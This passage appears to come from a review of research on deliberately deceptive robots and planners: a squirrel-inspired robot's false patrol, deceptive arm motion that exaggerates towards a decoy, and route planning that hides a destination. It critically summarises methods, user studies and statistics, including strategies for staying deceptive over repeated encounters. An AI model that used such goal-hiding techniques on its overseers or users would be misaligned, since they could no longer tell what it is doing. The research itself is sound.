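This rule works against a robot that isn't deceiving the competitor, because such a robot stops longer at fuller stores. With a threshold of three seconds, which Shim and Arkin later used on real robots, the competitor in the example would detect the store of ten items and miss both stores of one. During the false patrol, the squirrel robot exploits the rule by making long stops at empty places. The patrol also hides the real stores, because the squirrel robot stays away from them while the competitor is watching.

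As Shim and Arkin describe the rule, the competitor looks for the squirrel robot and never for the items, so the patrol is its only clue to where they are stored. Patrolling doesn't seem to protect the items either, since the squirrel robot has no behaviour for driving a thief away. An honest robot could avoid revealing its stores to a competitor with a three-second threshold by limiting every stop to two seconds, or by staying away from the stores altogether.

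Shim and Arkin compared the full deception only with an ordinary patrol. They didn't test a robot that leaves its real stores when it sees a competitor but doesn't visit empty ones, so their results can't separate the benefit of visiting empty stores from the benefit of no longer revealing the real ones.

A competitor with a different rule could even benefit from the false patrol. The simulation had three real stores and three empty places. A competitor that knew all six locations and picked one at random would find a store half the time. If it also knew about the trick, it could watch the robot visit the three empty places, rule them out, and find a store on its first try.

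### The simulated runs

Shim and Arkin ran the simulation 30 times with deception and 30 times without, and measured how long the competitor took to find a real store and begin stealing. The competitor took 10.4 minutes on average with deception and 7.69 minutes without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0009).

Deception delayed the theft by about 2.7 minutes, or 35%. The published standard deviations, about three minutes in each condition, give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.2 minutes for the delay. Times in the two conditions overlapped a good deal. Among the first ten runs in each, one robot using deception lost a store after 5.92 minutes, while one without deception didn't lose any until 12.03 minutes.

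The deception delayed the competitor but didn't keep the items safe, since the competitor reached a store in every published run. Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that delaying an enemy until reinforcements arrived could be enough for a robot guarding ammunition or supplies.

### The test on real robots

IEEE Spectrum wrote that Shim and Arkin had modelled the squirrel's behaviour in "a small mobile robot", but the times it quoted came from the simulation. The 2012 paper lists experiments on real robots as future work. Shim and Arkin ran those experiments with two wheeled Pioneer robots and reported the results in 2014.

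The laboratory had room for only two real stores, marked by blue baskets, and three empty places. The researchers skipped the collecting stage and assumed the stores were already full. With only two stores, the robot went back and forth between them on its true patrol, so the experiment did not use the formula for choosing among stores.

In the first phase, a person steered the competitor towards the squirrel robot by remote control. The squirrel robot recognised the orange ball mounted on the competitor and switched to visiting the empty places until the competitor left. This showed that the robot could change its behaviour on real hardware, but not that the change would deceive anyone.

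In the second phase, the competitor acted on its own. An external camera tracked the squirrel robot for it and reported any stop longer than three seconds. The competitor then drove to that spot, checked for items by their colour, and went back to wandering if it found none. Shim and Arkin gave it time limits of one to ten minutes, with five runs for each limit in each condition. The table gives the number of runs in which it found a real store:

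| Time limit in minutes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With deception | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Without deception | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The two conditions differ only at three and four minutes. Even the larger gap, at three minutes, would arise by chance about one time in six with so few runs. Shim and Arkin fitted a curve to each row and concluded from the slower rise with deception that the algorithm worked on real robots. Since the rows are identical everywhere else, that conclusion rests on two time limits and 20 runs. (The report also prints the two fitted equations under the wrong headings, which makes deception look worse than no deception.)

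The physical results are in the same direction as the simulation's, but they would be weak evidence on their own. Both tests also used the same kind of competitor, one that takes a long stop as the sign of a store.

### Deceiving without a model of the observer

The squirrel robot's program needs only a detector for the competitor, a list of empty places and an instruction to go to them. It does not represent what the competitor sees, believes or wants. IEEE Spectrum introduced the work by explaining that to fool someone, you have to imagine how they will interpret your actions. Here the designers did this for the robot. They wrote the competitor's rule as well as the squirrel robot's, so they knew in advance that a long stop would attract the competitor.

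The squirrel-inspired robot fits the broad version of Wagner and Arkin's thesis, in which a deceiver's knowledge of its observer can be tacit. It counts against any stronger version that requires the robot itself to reason about the observer, because its false patrol meets Bond and Robinson's definition of deception without such reasoning.

A fixed rule takes little computation, but the robot has no way to detect whether its deception is working. It would keep visiting empty places even if the competitor had stopped paying attention or had learned to ignore them. In the physical version, the colour orange triggered the deception, so a friendly robot carrying an orange ball would have triggered it too. Wagner's card-playing robot, by contrast, could adjust to its opponents.

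Biologists face a similar question about animals, but they can't answer it by reading a program. *Influences on the food-storing behaviour of the grey squirrel*, a thesis based on field and laboratory studies, found that squirrels respond flexibly to other squirrels nearby, but that they could do this by reacting to observable cues, without higher cognitive skills.

Researchers have more often credited birds of the crow family with understanding what a rival can see. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, seven jays could hide food in a tray that a neighbouring bird could see or in one behind a barrier. They put a median of 71% of the food in the hidden tray when a neighbour was present and 54% when none was, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few birds.

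Simple rules don't always explain animal behavior, however. Western scrub-jays move their food after another bird has watched them hide it, and one computer model attributed this to stress, which was supposed to make the birds store more. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested that explanation and rejected it.

The squirrel robot shows that switching from real stores to empty ones when a rival appears doesn't require understanding the rival's mind, even though it looks as if it does. The robot can't show how any of these animals think.

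### Bluffing in a mob

The same laboratory also studied bluffing. Some birds mob a predator, gathering to harass it until it leaves, and a bird too weak to fight might join in as though it were strong. Davis and Arkin modelled this in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* (2012), using a theory by the biologists Johnstone and Grafen about how some dishonest signals can survive among mostly honest ones.

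Arkin suggested to IEEE Spectrum that a threatened military robot could pretend to be able to fight, because revealing its weakness would risk capture or destruction. Unlike the squirrel robot's deception, which concerned the location of its stores, this one would concern the robot's abilities. It is also riskier, because an opponent would test the bluff by attacking.

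## How can a robot's movement suggest the wrong goal?

Wagner and Arkin's robot misled its seeker with the markers it knocked over, and the squirrel robot misled a thief by where it stopped. A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles can also mislead an observer, who has only its movement to go on. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa worked out how a robot can plan such a movement. They added a study of repeated deception in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), which reports seven studies with people.

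Under one definition, a movement is deceptive if it makes the observer believe that the robot is heading somewhere other than its true goal. Strictly, this excludes movements that only leave the observer unsure of the goal, but the researchers who use the definition include them too.

### How people would make a robot deceive

In the first study, six volunteers aged 19 to 67 and a senior animation designer drew paths for a robot that was a disc on a screen, with no eyes or face to deceive with. Nine of the eleven scenes had two possible goals, and the other two had three. In each scene, the volunteers first drew the path they would normally expect, which was always a straight line, and then a deceptive one.

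In the two-goal scenes, 67% of the deceptive paths exaggerated the movement towards the decoy. Most of these went over the top of the decoy, often circling it as if hovering, before turning to the true goal. Another 14% switched between suggesting one goal and the other, about 5% stayed ambiguous for as long as possible, and 7% went to the decoy first without exaggerating. The rest did something else, such as moving as if the robot were broken.

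Dragan and colleagues matched these strategies to Whaley's forms of deception. Exaggerating corresponds to decoying, which presents false information. Switching corresponds to dazzling and ambiguity to masking, both of which hide true information.

The percentages are rough. Six people each drew one path for nine scenes, which gives 54 paths, so 5% is about three drawings. The volunteers also switched strategies between scenes to try something new, so the rarer strategies might have been even rarer if each person had drawn only one path.

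In the animator's main path, the disc moved sideways until it lined up with the decoy, then headed for the decoy and turned to the true goal only when it had almost arrived. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous, veered to the decoy and wavered between the two goals. He thought this path was less deceptive because the observer would believe in the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence.

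Some volunteers wanted to control the robot's speed as well as the shape of its path. Most thought the robot should dart to its goal at the end, before anyone could react. Others pointed out that people who are lost walk slowly, so a slow robot would look undecided.

### What the observer infers

To plan a deceptive movement, the robot needs to predict what an observer will conclude from each part of it. Dragan and colleagues took their model of the observer from work on making robots easier to understand, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) set out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. It is a naive observer, who judges each goal by wasted effort, as in the example of the walker between the bakery and the station. The model turns that reasoning into probabilities:

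P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

- P(G | S→Q) is the probability the observer gives to goal G after seeing the robot move from its start S to its current position Q.
- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G beforehand.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the current position to G.
- V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting to G from the start.
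- Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of seeing this movement if the robot is heading for G. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises, so wasteful paths are unlikely but possible. They then calculate what share of the total probability of all paths from S to G belongs to those that begin with the observed movement. Because they can't add up infinitely many paths, they approximate each sum using only its lowest-cost path.

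If the robot's goal is G, the three costs give the effort it has wasted, C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G). An observer who initially considers every goal equally likely assigns each one a probability proportional to exp(−wasted effort).

For example, suppose two bottles stand 6 decimetres apart and the robot's hand starts 5 decimetres from each. The cost is the distance travelled, and the hand takes the shortest path to each position below.

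| Where the hand is | Distance travelled | Distance to true goal | Distance to decoy | Waste if going to true goal | Waste if going to decoy | Probability of true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the straight line to the true goal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.92 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.92 |
| On the centre line between the bottles | 3 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Out on the decoy's side | 3.35 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.85 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
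| Out on the true goal's side | 3.35 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.85 | 4.85 | 0.98 |

In the third row, the hand has moved farther than necessary whichever bottle it is reaching for, but the excess is 4 decimetres greater if it is reaching for the true goal. The decoy is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. If distance were measured in centimetres, the difference would be 40 instead of 4 and the modelled observer would be nearly certain, so the scale used for distance determines how quickly the observer becomes confident.

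The term for the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when Z scales the probabilities. The probabilities then depend only on how much closer the robot is to each goal than when it started. The modelled observer therefore has no memory of the path. A hand that loops twice around the decoy produces the same belief as a hand that goes straight to the same spot.

### Three objectives for three strategies

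With this observer, each of the main strategies becomes a score that a computer can add up along a path.

- To exaggerate, the robot makes the probability of the decoy as high as possible, summed over the whole movement. With only two goals, this is the same as making the probability of the true goal as low as possible.
- To switch, it follows a timetable of which goal to suggest when. Dragan and colleagues used the decoy for the first quarter of the movement, the true goal for the second, the decoy again for the third and the true goal for the last.
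- To stay ambiguous, it makes the gap between the probabilities of the two goals as small as possible throughout.

Trajectory optimisation then finds a path with a good score. The computer starts with the straight line to the true goal, stored as a row of points equally spaced in time. It works out which way to shift each point to improve the score, shifts them all slightly, and repeats. The start and end stay fixed, so under the first objective the line bulges towards the decoy. A penalty keeps the robot away from obstacles. The cost Dragan and colleagues actually used was the square of the robot's speed summed over time, which also makes a straight line the most efficient path.

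Each adjustment spreads smoothly to neighbouring points. This speeds up the search but discourages sharp turns. The method therefore could not reproduce the animator's path, which lined the disc up with the decoy before approaching it. The search can also settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

The scores help explain why most of the volunteers chose to exaggerate. Under the model, the ambiguous path keeps the true goal's probability near 0.5, and the switching path raises it whenever the robot switches toward the true goal. The exaggerating path keeps it low nearly the whole way, so the observer is confident in the wrong goal.

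### Clear motion from the same model

Dragan and Srinivasa had built the observer model to help robots make their goals clear early, a property they call legibility. For example, a robot clearing a table with a person should show early which object it is reaching for. To score a path's legibility, they add up the probability of the true goal along the path, giving more weight to the early parts. In the thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan describes exaggerating towards a decoy as the opposite of legibility. When there are two possible goals, the robot minimises the legibility score instead of maximising it.

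The last two rows of the table are mirror images for this reason. A hand that swings out on the true goal's side makes its goal clearer than a hand on the straight line, at 0.98 against 0.92, although both are 2.5 decimetres from the bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa did not tell the robot to exaggerate; the optimisation produced the exaggeration because moving away from a bottle is an inefficient way to reach it.

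Legible motion is therefore less predictable, meaning it departs from the path people would expect if they already knew the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still defines legibility and predictability this way.

Exaggerating a path helps only up to a point. In a simple two-goal scene, the optimisation will push the path outwards forever, because each push slightly improves the legibility score. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people online a disc following one of seven paths, each with a different cap on how inefficient it could be. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40, then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path. Those who saw one with a cap of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw one with a cap of 40, and more likely to believe that the disc was going to neither goal. Deceptive paths should have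 the same problem, because an overdone swing towards the decoy could make the observer stop assuming that the robot is heading efficiently for any goal.

The model must also match what people consider efficient. For a disc or a human arm, people expected roughly a straight line. For HERB, a two-armed robot at Carnegie Mellon, their expectations varied, and when Dragan and Srinivasa interviewed five more people, each imagined a different movement. One thought the hand would knock over the nearer object, and another that the robot would move one joint at a time.

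The observer's viewpoint matters as well. In Dragan's thesis, a sideways swing that shows the robot's goal clearly to someone across the table is much less clear to someone beside the robot. Deceptive motion also relies on observers inferring a goal from movement, so a swing planned for one observer may not fool another.

A robot with this model can also check whether it is misleading someone by accident. Dragan reports that people working with a robot sometimes mistook ordinary efficient movements for deceptive ones. When two objects are close together, the direct path to one may at first look like a reach for the other.

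Later researchers have treated clear and unclear motion as one scale. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a system that takes a number from −1 to 1 and produces a movement with that degree of clarity. They call the low end "ambiguous", but their score is lowest when the robot is close to the wrong object, so the low end includes motion that misleads. They tested the system only in simulated reaching tasks, without human observers.

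Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, plan a single path meant to reveal a robot's goal to friendly observers and hide it from hostile ones. Each observer can see only part of the area. In one simulated scene, a straight path scored 0.438 for legibility with both a friendly and a hostile observer. A path that used a decoy scored 0.539 with the friendly observer and 0.294 with the hostile one. A path that skirted the hostile observer's field of view scored 0.540 and 0, respectively.

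The zero is partly a convention, since Yammanuru and colleagues assign every goal a probability of 0 if an observer sees nothing, and a real enemy could still guess. But avoiding an observer is a sensible option, and Dragan and colleagues' robot did not have it because it was always in full view.

### Were people fooled?

In their second study, Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 234 who passed an attention check. Each person watched one clip of the disc, guessed its goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The disc followed the straight path, the optimised exaggerating path, the animator's path or a volunteer's hovering path, and the clip stopped near the beginning, middle or end.

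All three deceptive paths fooled significantly more people than the straight one, and all three worked very well at the middle point. Near the end, 65% of those who saw the optimised path named the right goal, because its smooth curve revealed the turn early. The volunteer's hovering path kept people guessing wrong for longest and did better than the animator's. The animator's path was weak at the start because some viewers took its sideways move for a turn back towards the true goal.

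Dragan and colleagues conclude that the model performs almost as well as the expert. However, their test for equivalence gave p = 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance, and they compared the two in only one scene. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) criticise research on clear motion for similarly narrow tests, since a planner that does best between two fixed points may not do best elsewhere.

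The third study compared the three optimised strategies. It recruited 360 people and kept 313. Each clip stopped at one of six moments. Exaggerating fooled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant (p < 0.0001).

This ranking favours movement that suggests the false goal over movement that hides the true one. Viewers had to pick one of two goals, so a viewer who was guessing would still be right half the time. Perfect ambiguity can therefore score at most 50%, while perfect exaggeration can score 100%. Ambiguity may be good enough for a robot that only needs to keep an opponent from being sure.

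The viewers' comments also show where the model differs from people. Many who saw the ambiguous path were unsure, as intended, but a surprising number were certain that the disc was "clearly" going to one side while it was moving straight up the middle. Those who saw the switching path judged by the disc's last movement or by the side where it had spent more time. The modelled observer uses neither clue, because its inference depends only on the disc's current position. This may partly explain why switching worked less well than the model predicted, though Dragan and colleagues suggest the choice of stopping points could also explain it.

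### From a disc to an arm

HERB's arm has seven joints, so the computer has to adjust seven angles instead of two coordinates at each point on the path. Planning still took less than a second. In the fourth study, 120 people recruited online judged either the deceptive reach or a direct one, again stopped at one of three moments. The deceptive reach misled significantly more people than the direct one (p < 0.0001).

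Several of the viewers it fooled reasoned as the model assumes, saying that the first movement to the left would have been inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. So the assumption held up for this reach, even though people disagree about how HERB should move. When the arm later turned towards its true goal, some viewers explained away the turn, for instance as the robot getting the correct angle to grasp the decoy. A few guessed the goal correctly from the start, but based their guess on mistaken ideas about how the arm worked.

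The fifth study reversed the roles and recorded six people reaching deceptively for objects on a table. Three exaggerated their reach towards the other object and changed course just before touching it, much as the robot did. One first lined up their hand with the decoy, as the animator had, and another signalled mainly with their torso. The sixth moved to the decoy in the ordinary way, arguing that in a game an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious. Jian and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their students' drawings of routes. The optimisation does not account for suspicion, and online viewers who see only one clip have little reason to be suspicious.

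### Trust, intelligence and excuses

In the sixth study, twelve people aged 20 to 44 played a game against the real robot. They had to work out which of two bottles it was reaching for and take that bottle first, with more points for acting faster. The robot reached directly in two practice rounds, once for each bottle, and then deceptively in the third round. Players rated the robot on a seven-point scale before and after the deception.

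Participants rated the robot a better adversary afterwards (p < 0.001) and trusted it less (p < 0.01). They also found it more engaging (p = 0.032), but this result was no longer significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. Its intelligence rating rose by 0.75 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Dragan and colleagues still list engagement and intelligence in their closing discussion among the ratings that deception significantly increased.

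Seven players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose and five did not. Three of those five thought the arm had to move oddly for mechanical reasons, and one said it "had to stretch". This explanation comes easily because few people know how a seven-jointed arm has to move, and the deceptive path looks much like a clumsy reach. The other two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. They had noticed the deception but attributed it to a person, which is close to Mahon's view of who can deceive.

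The ratings tended to change more among players who thought the deception was intentional, but with groups of only seven and five, this is weak evidence. One player who thought it was intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had broken no rules but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

The study had no comparison group that lost to an honest robot. The adversary rating rose even among players who saw no intent, so the robot becoming harder to beat may explain some of the increase. The fall in trust is harder to explain that way, given what the players said about being tricked.

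### When the robot deceives repeatedly

Each of these tests involved a single deception. Constant exaggeration, like the false trail and the false patrol, helps an observer who has recognized the deception. If there are only two goals, that observer can tell which one is true.

Dragan and colleagues treated the repeated encounter as a game. In each round the robot either lies, by exaggerating its movement towards the decoy, or is truthful, by moving legibly towards the true goal. The observer either trusts or distrusts the movement, gaining 1 point for inferring the true goal and losing 1 for getting it wrong. The robot's score is the negative of the observer's. If the robot lies with probability p, an observer who trusts it can expect 1 − 2p points per round and one who distrusts it can expect 2p − 1. Unless p is 0.5, one of these is positive, and the observer can gain points on average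 by choosing that response. The robot's safest policy is therefore to lie at random half the time, so it must be good at legible motion as well as deceptive motion.

In the seventh study, 60 people recruited online each watched the disc in six scenes, and 51 of them passed the attention check. The video paused halfway so they could guess the goal, then showed where the disc went. One group saw exaggerated motion every time and another saw ambiguous motion. The third saw what Dragan and colleagues call the optimal strategy, which is to deceive in the first round, when nobody expects it, and mix deceptive and truthful motion afterwards. For this group, the disc's motion was deceptive in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6.

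In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, ambiguity fooled significantly more people than constant exaggeration did (p < 0.01). Over all six rounds, the two did not differ significantly. The mixed strategy worked better than either, because people who had sometimes seen the disc move without deception kept trusting its movements and were still fooled in the last round.

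The mixed strategy's advantage depended on that trust. Someone who believed the disc every time would have been wrong in four of the six rounds, compared with an average of three for someone guessing at random. Dragan and colleagues expected that over many more rounds people would come to trust the movement only half the time. The mixed strategy would then fool them in about half the rounds, no more often than ambiguous movement would.

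## How can a planned route hide its destination?

Unlike Dragan's robot arm, which could bend its movement in almost any direction, a vehicle on a road network can only choose among routes, so how well it can hide its destination depends on the map. Masters and Sardina worked out how close a vehicle can get to its goal before an observer can tell where it is going, and compared four ways of planning the route. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) credit them with turning deceptive routes into a formal planning problem.

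Suppose an assassin is waiting for a convoy whose true destination is 10 km from its starting point. A decoy destination is 12 km from the starting point and 8 km from the true destination.

### How the observer ranks the destinations

The observer in this work is a goal-recognition program based on a method by Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner. For each possible goal, the method finds the lowest-cost route through every place where the observer has seen the agent, and the lowest-cost route that misses at least one of those places. The less that passing through all the observed places adds to the cost, the more probable the goal.

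Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, simplified this method. They replaced the route that misses an observed place with the cheapest route overall, which any route planner can find. This changes the result only when every cheapest route to some goal runs through the observed places. For instance, on a grid without diagonal moves, an agent might walk straight north with one goal ahead and another on each side. The original method gives the goal ahead a probability of 0.342 and each of the others 0.329, while the simpler one gives each goal a third. None of the randomly generated test problems produced such a case.

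They also proved that this observer needs only the agent's start and current position to rank the goals. As in Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the distance travelled so far cancels out, which leaves one number for each goal:

distance from the current position to the goal − distance from the start to the goal

The observer favours the goal with the lowest number, which is the one the agent has made the most progress towards. If the convoy is now 6 km from its true destination and 9 km from the decoy, it has come 4 km closer to the true destination and only 3 km closer to the decoy, so the observer favours the true destination.

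*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives the example of an airport security system that knows where a passenger entered and where they are now. The system could rank the gates the passenger might be heading for without tracking every detour.

A planner designed to deceive an observer can work out, before the agent moves, which places on the map would reveal the goal.

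### Truthful and deceptive steps

A step is truthful, in Masters and Sardina's definition, if the observer considers the true goal more probable than any other goal at that point. Every other step is deceptive, including one where the true goal ties with a decoy. If a decoy is strictly more probable, the step also shows the false, and the gap between the two probabilities measures how strongly. For hiding the true, the measure is entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally likely and zero when the observer is certain. (The published formula lacks the minus sign that entropy needs, so taken literally it would reward certainty.)

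If the observer has no initial preference among the goals, every path begins with a tie, which counts as deceptive. Every path ends truthfully, because the observer sees the agent stop at its goal. The last deceptive point is the step after which the path stays truthful until the end. A path is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful. The difference matters to the convoy because an assassin may need to identify its destination correctly only once.

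A good path should put its last deceptive point as late as possible, but the number of steps before that point is a poor measure of lateness. Suppose one path stops being deceptive at step 312, with 200 steps left, and another stops at step 203, with 10 left. The second, shorter path is better because its agent has almost arrived when the observer works out where it is going. An agent could also circle a decoy for hours, deceiving the observer without getting any closer to its destination.

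Masters and Sardina measure path completion, which is the distance from the start to the true goal minus the distance that remains. If a convoy starts 10 km from its destination, drives 30 km and is now 4 km away, its path completion is 6 km. This measure distinguishes a route that deceives for longer from one that keeps deceiving until the convoy is closer to its destination.

### How close the deceiver can get

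Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. On the road between the goals, the observer favours whichever goal is close by, so somewhere along it there is a tie. If the tie is at a distance r from the true goal, it is at c − r from the decoy. The agent's progress towards the two goals must be equal there:

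a − r = b − (c − r)

r = (c + a − b) / 2

For the convoy, r is (8 + 10 − 12)/2, or 3 km. At that point the convoy is 3 km from its true destination and 5 km from the decoy, so it is 7 km closer to each than it was at the start.

The convoy cannot get closer than r to the true destination, by any route, and still deceive the observer. The two destinations are 8 km apart, so a place 2 km from the true one must be at least 6 km from the decoy. A convoy there has come 8 km closer to the true destination and at most 6 km closer to the decoy, so the observer favours the true one. The same argument works for any distance below r, as long as roads are equally long in both directions. The convoy can therefore deceive the observer for at most 7 of its 10 km of progress. Masters and Sardina call r the radius of maximum probability.

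Subtracting r from a gives the greatest progress the agent can conceal, (a + b − c)/2. Swapping a and b doesn't change this value, so a convoy that was really going to the decoy could also conceal 7 km of progress, but it would still have 5 km to go when the observer found out.

The formula also shows which decoys are useful. If the true goal lies on the shortest route to the decoy, b equals a + c and the radius is zero, so the observer can't rule out the decoy until the agent stops. If the goals lie in opposite directions from the start, c equals a + b and the radius equals a, so any progress towards the true goal reveals it. When there are several decoys, the planner calculates a radius for each and uses the smallest, since a tie with one decoy is enough to make a step deceptive. With five possible goals, this takes nine shortest-path calculations and doesn't require any probabilities.

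A place outside the radius isn't necessarily deceptive. In a grid example from Masters and Sardina's later paper, the radius is about 3.5. When the agent is at one cell 4 units from the true goal, the observer favours the decoy, but when it is at another cell about 10 units away, the observer favours the true goal. The agent therefore has to pass through the right place at the edge of the radius. To find it, the planner starts at the true goal and follows the shortest route towards the decoy until it reaches the first deceptive place, called the target node. Road maps and grids may have no place exactly at the radius, so the deception may end a little earlier.

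### Four ways to plan the route

Masters and Sardina describe four strategies, all of which pass through the target node:

- The agent takes the shortest route to the decoy and then goes on to the true goal.
- The agent takes the shortest route to the target node and then goes on to the true goal.
- The agent also heads for the target node, but the route search favours places nearer the decoy. It does this by inflating its estimate of the remaining distance wherever the true goal is closer than the decoy.
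- The planner deletes every truthful place from the map and finds the shortest route to the target node through what is left.

If the convoy could drive in straight lines across open ground, a route that went to the decoy first would be 20 km long. A route that went straight to the target node and on to the destination would be only about 13.07 km, but almost all of it would be truthful. The places where the two goals tie form a curve from the start to the target node, and the straight line between those two points runs on the true destination's side of the curve. If the planner deletes the truthful places, the convoy has to follow the curve instead, which adds only about 20 metres and makes every step up to the target node deceptive.

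The curve is only a small improvement on the straight line. Along the straight line, the convoy's progress towards its true destination is never more than about 0.4 km ahead of its progress towards the decoy, so the observer only slightly favours the true destination. Along the curve, the observer is undecided and could still guess right half the time. A convoy that has reached the decoy has come 12 km closer to it and only 2 km closer to the true destination. The curve and the route through the decoy both count as fully deceptive, although only the visit to the decoy would make the observer confident in the wrong destination.

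### The test on game maps

Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 problems based on video-game maps, adding three extra possible goals at random places in each. They checked each route at several points before the radius, set at percentages of the distance to it. The table gives average route lengths, planning times relative to the time taken to plan the shortest path, and the percentage of routes that were deceptive at each point.

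| Route | Length | Planning time | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 1 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight to target node | 245.2 | 10 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Target node, favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Target node, truthful places deleted | 248.7 | 6,845 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

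Going to the decoy first made the route 74% longer than the shortest path. Deleting truthful places was just as reliable and added only 15%, which counts against the common idea that a deceptive route must be long and winding. The deletion method was slow because the program worked out whether each place was truthful during the search. Masters and Sardina point out that a planner using the same map repeatedly could do this once in advance.

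The two less demanding methods were deceptive only part of the time, and favouring the decoy's side brought no clear benefit. Even the shortest path was deceptive at the halfway point in 40% of problems. With three decoys scattered over the map, a route planned without deception is often efficient for more than one goal.

The two perfect scores were largely guaranteed, because the planner deletes every place that its model of the observer classifies as truthful, and the observer it has to fool ranks the goals in almost the same way as that model. The useful findings are how much effort full deception takes and how often the less demanding methods fail.

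No people watched these routes, and Masters and Sardina expect that a person would see through one of the routes that scored perfectly. An agent that reaches a decoy and doesn't stop has shown that the decoy isn't its goal. The program doesn't account for this because it measures only progress, so it remains deceived until the agent reaches the target node. Masters and Sardina suggest that the direct route to the target node might fool a person for longer.

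Their observer is also naive, which they consider reasonable for a first encounter. Later work has begun to relax this assumption. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) let the observer lower its confidence when an agent behaves inefficiently. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider an observer that learns.

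### Scoring every place on the map

The radius measures how far deception can last but not how strong it is along the way. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) instead gives every place a score for the strength of deception there. The score can be the decoy's lead over the true goal, the entropy of the observer's beliefs, or a weighted mix of the two. The score accounts for all the decoys, whereas the target node depends on only one.

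The planner then solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each link on the map gets a 1 if the agent uses it and a 0 if not. The route must run from the start to the true goal, leave every place in between as often as it enters, and stay within a distance budget. Of the routes that meet these conditions, the solver picks the one with the highest total score. Each link in a route adds its length multiplied by (1 + the score of the place it leads to).

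This formula rewards distance as well as deception. When the score is the decoy's lead, it never falls below −1, so extra distance never reduces the total. An agent with a large budget therefore drives in loops. In a small example, the entropy version began with a loop near the start and stopped being deceptive with two-fifths of the way to the last deceptive point still to go. All the goals are equally likely at the start, so an agent can keep the observer uncertain by staying there. This makes the deception last longer without carrying it further along the route, which is the problem that path completion was meant to expose.

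Xu and colleagues also tested their routes and the four earlier strategies against a recogniser that uses more of the journey's history. Going to the decoy first worked best early on, but then declined faster than any other strategy, because the recogniser revised its prediction as soon as the agent left the decoy. This supports Masters and Sardina's warning about human observers. Deleting truthful places was still the best of the four earlier strategies.

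The new version that used the decoy's lead did better than deleting truthful places with two possible goals, and about as well with three to five. The entropy version did better only with four or more. As the number of goals rose from two to five, the recogniser's accuracy score against the entropy version fell from about 0.8 to below 0.5. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since a random guess is right half the time with two goals and a fifth of the time with five.

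This method is slow on large maps because the solver's running time grows exponentially with map size. In *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* (2020), Xu, Hu and colleagues report that scoring every place took an average of two and a half hours on maps with thousands of places. To shorten this, they merge squares of neighbouring cells, plan a deceptive route on the smaller map, and use that route to guide a second search on a simplified version of the full map.

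Merging map cells into two-by-two blocks cut the scoring time to about 19 minutes, and eight-by-eight blocks cut it to 3 seconds. But merging also removes detail that deceptive routes depend on. Just before the last deceptive point, 86% of routes planned on the full map to favour a decoy were still deceptive, compared with 80% for two-by-two blocks and 52% for eight-by-eight blocks.

Fang and colleagues' agent plans its route in short stretches instead of all at once. It compares possible stretches, chooses one at random, with better stretches more likely to be chosen, and repeats the process after moving. This lets it change its goal, its budget or its degree of deception on the way. The observer is still passive and expects an optimal path.

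### Deception in tasks other than travel

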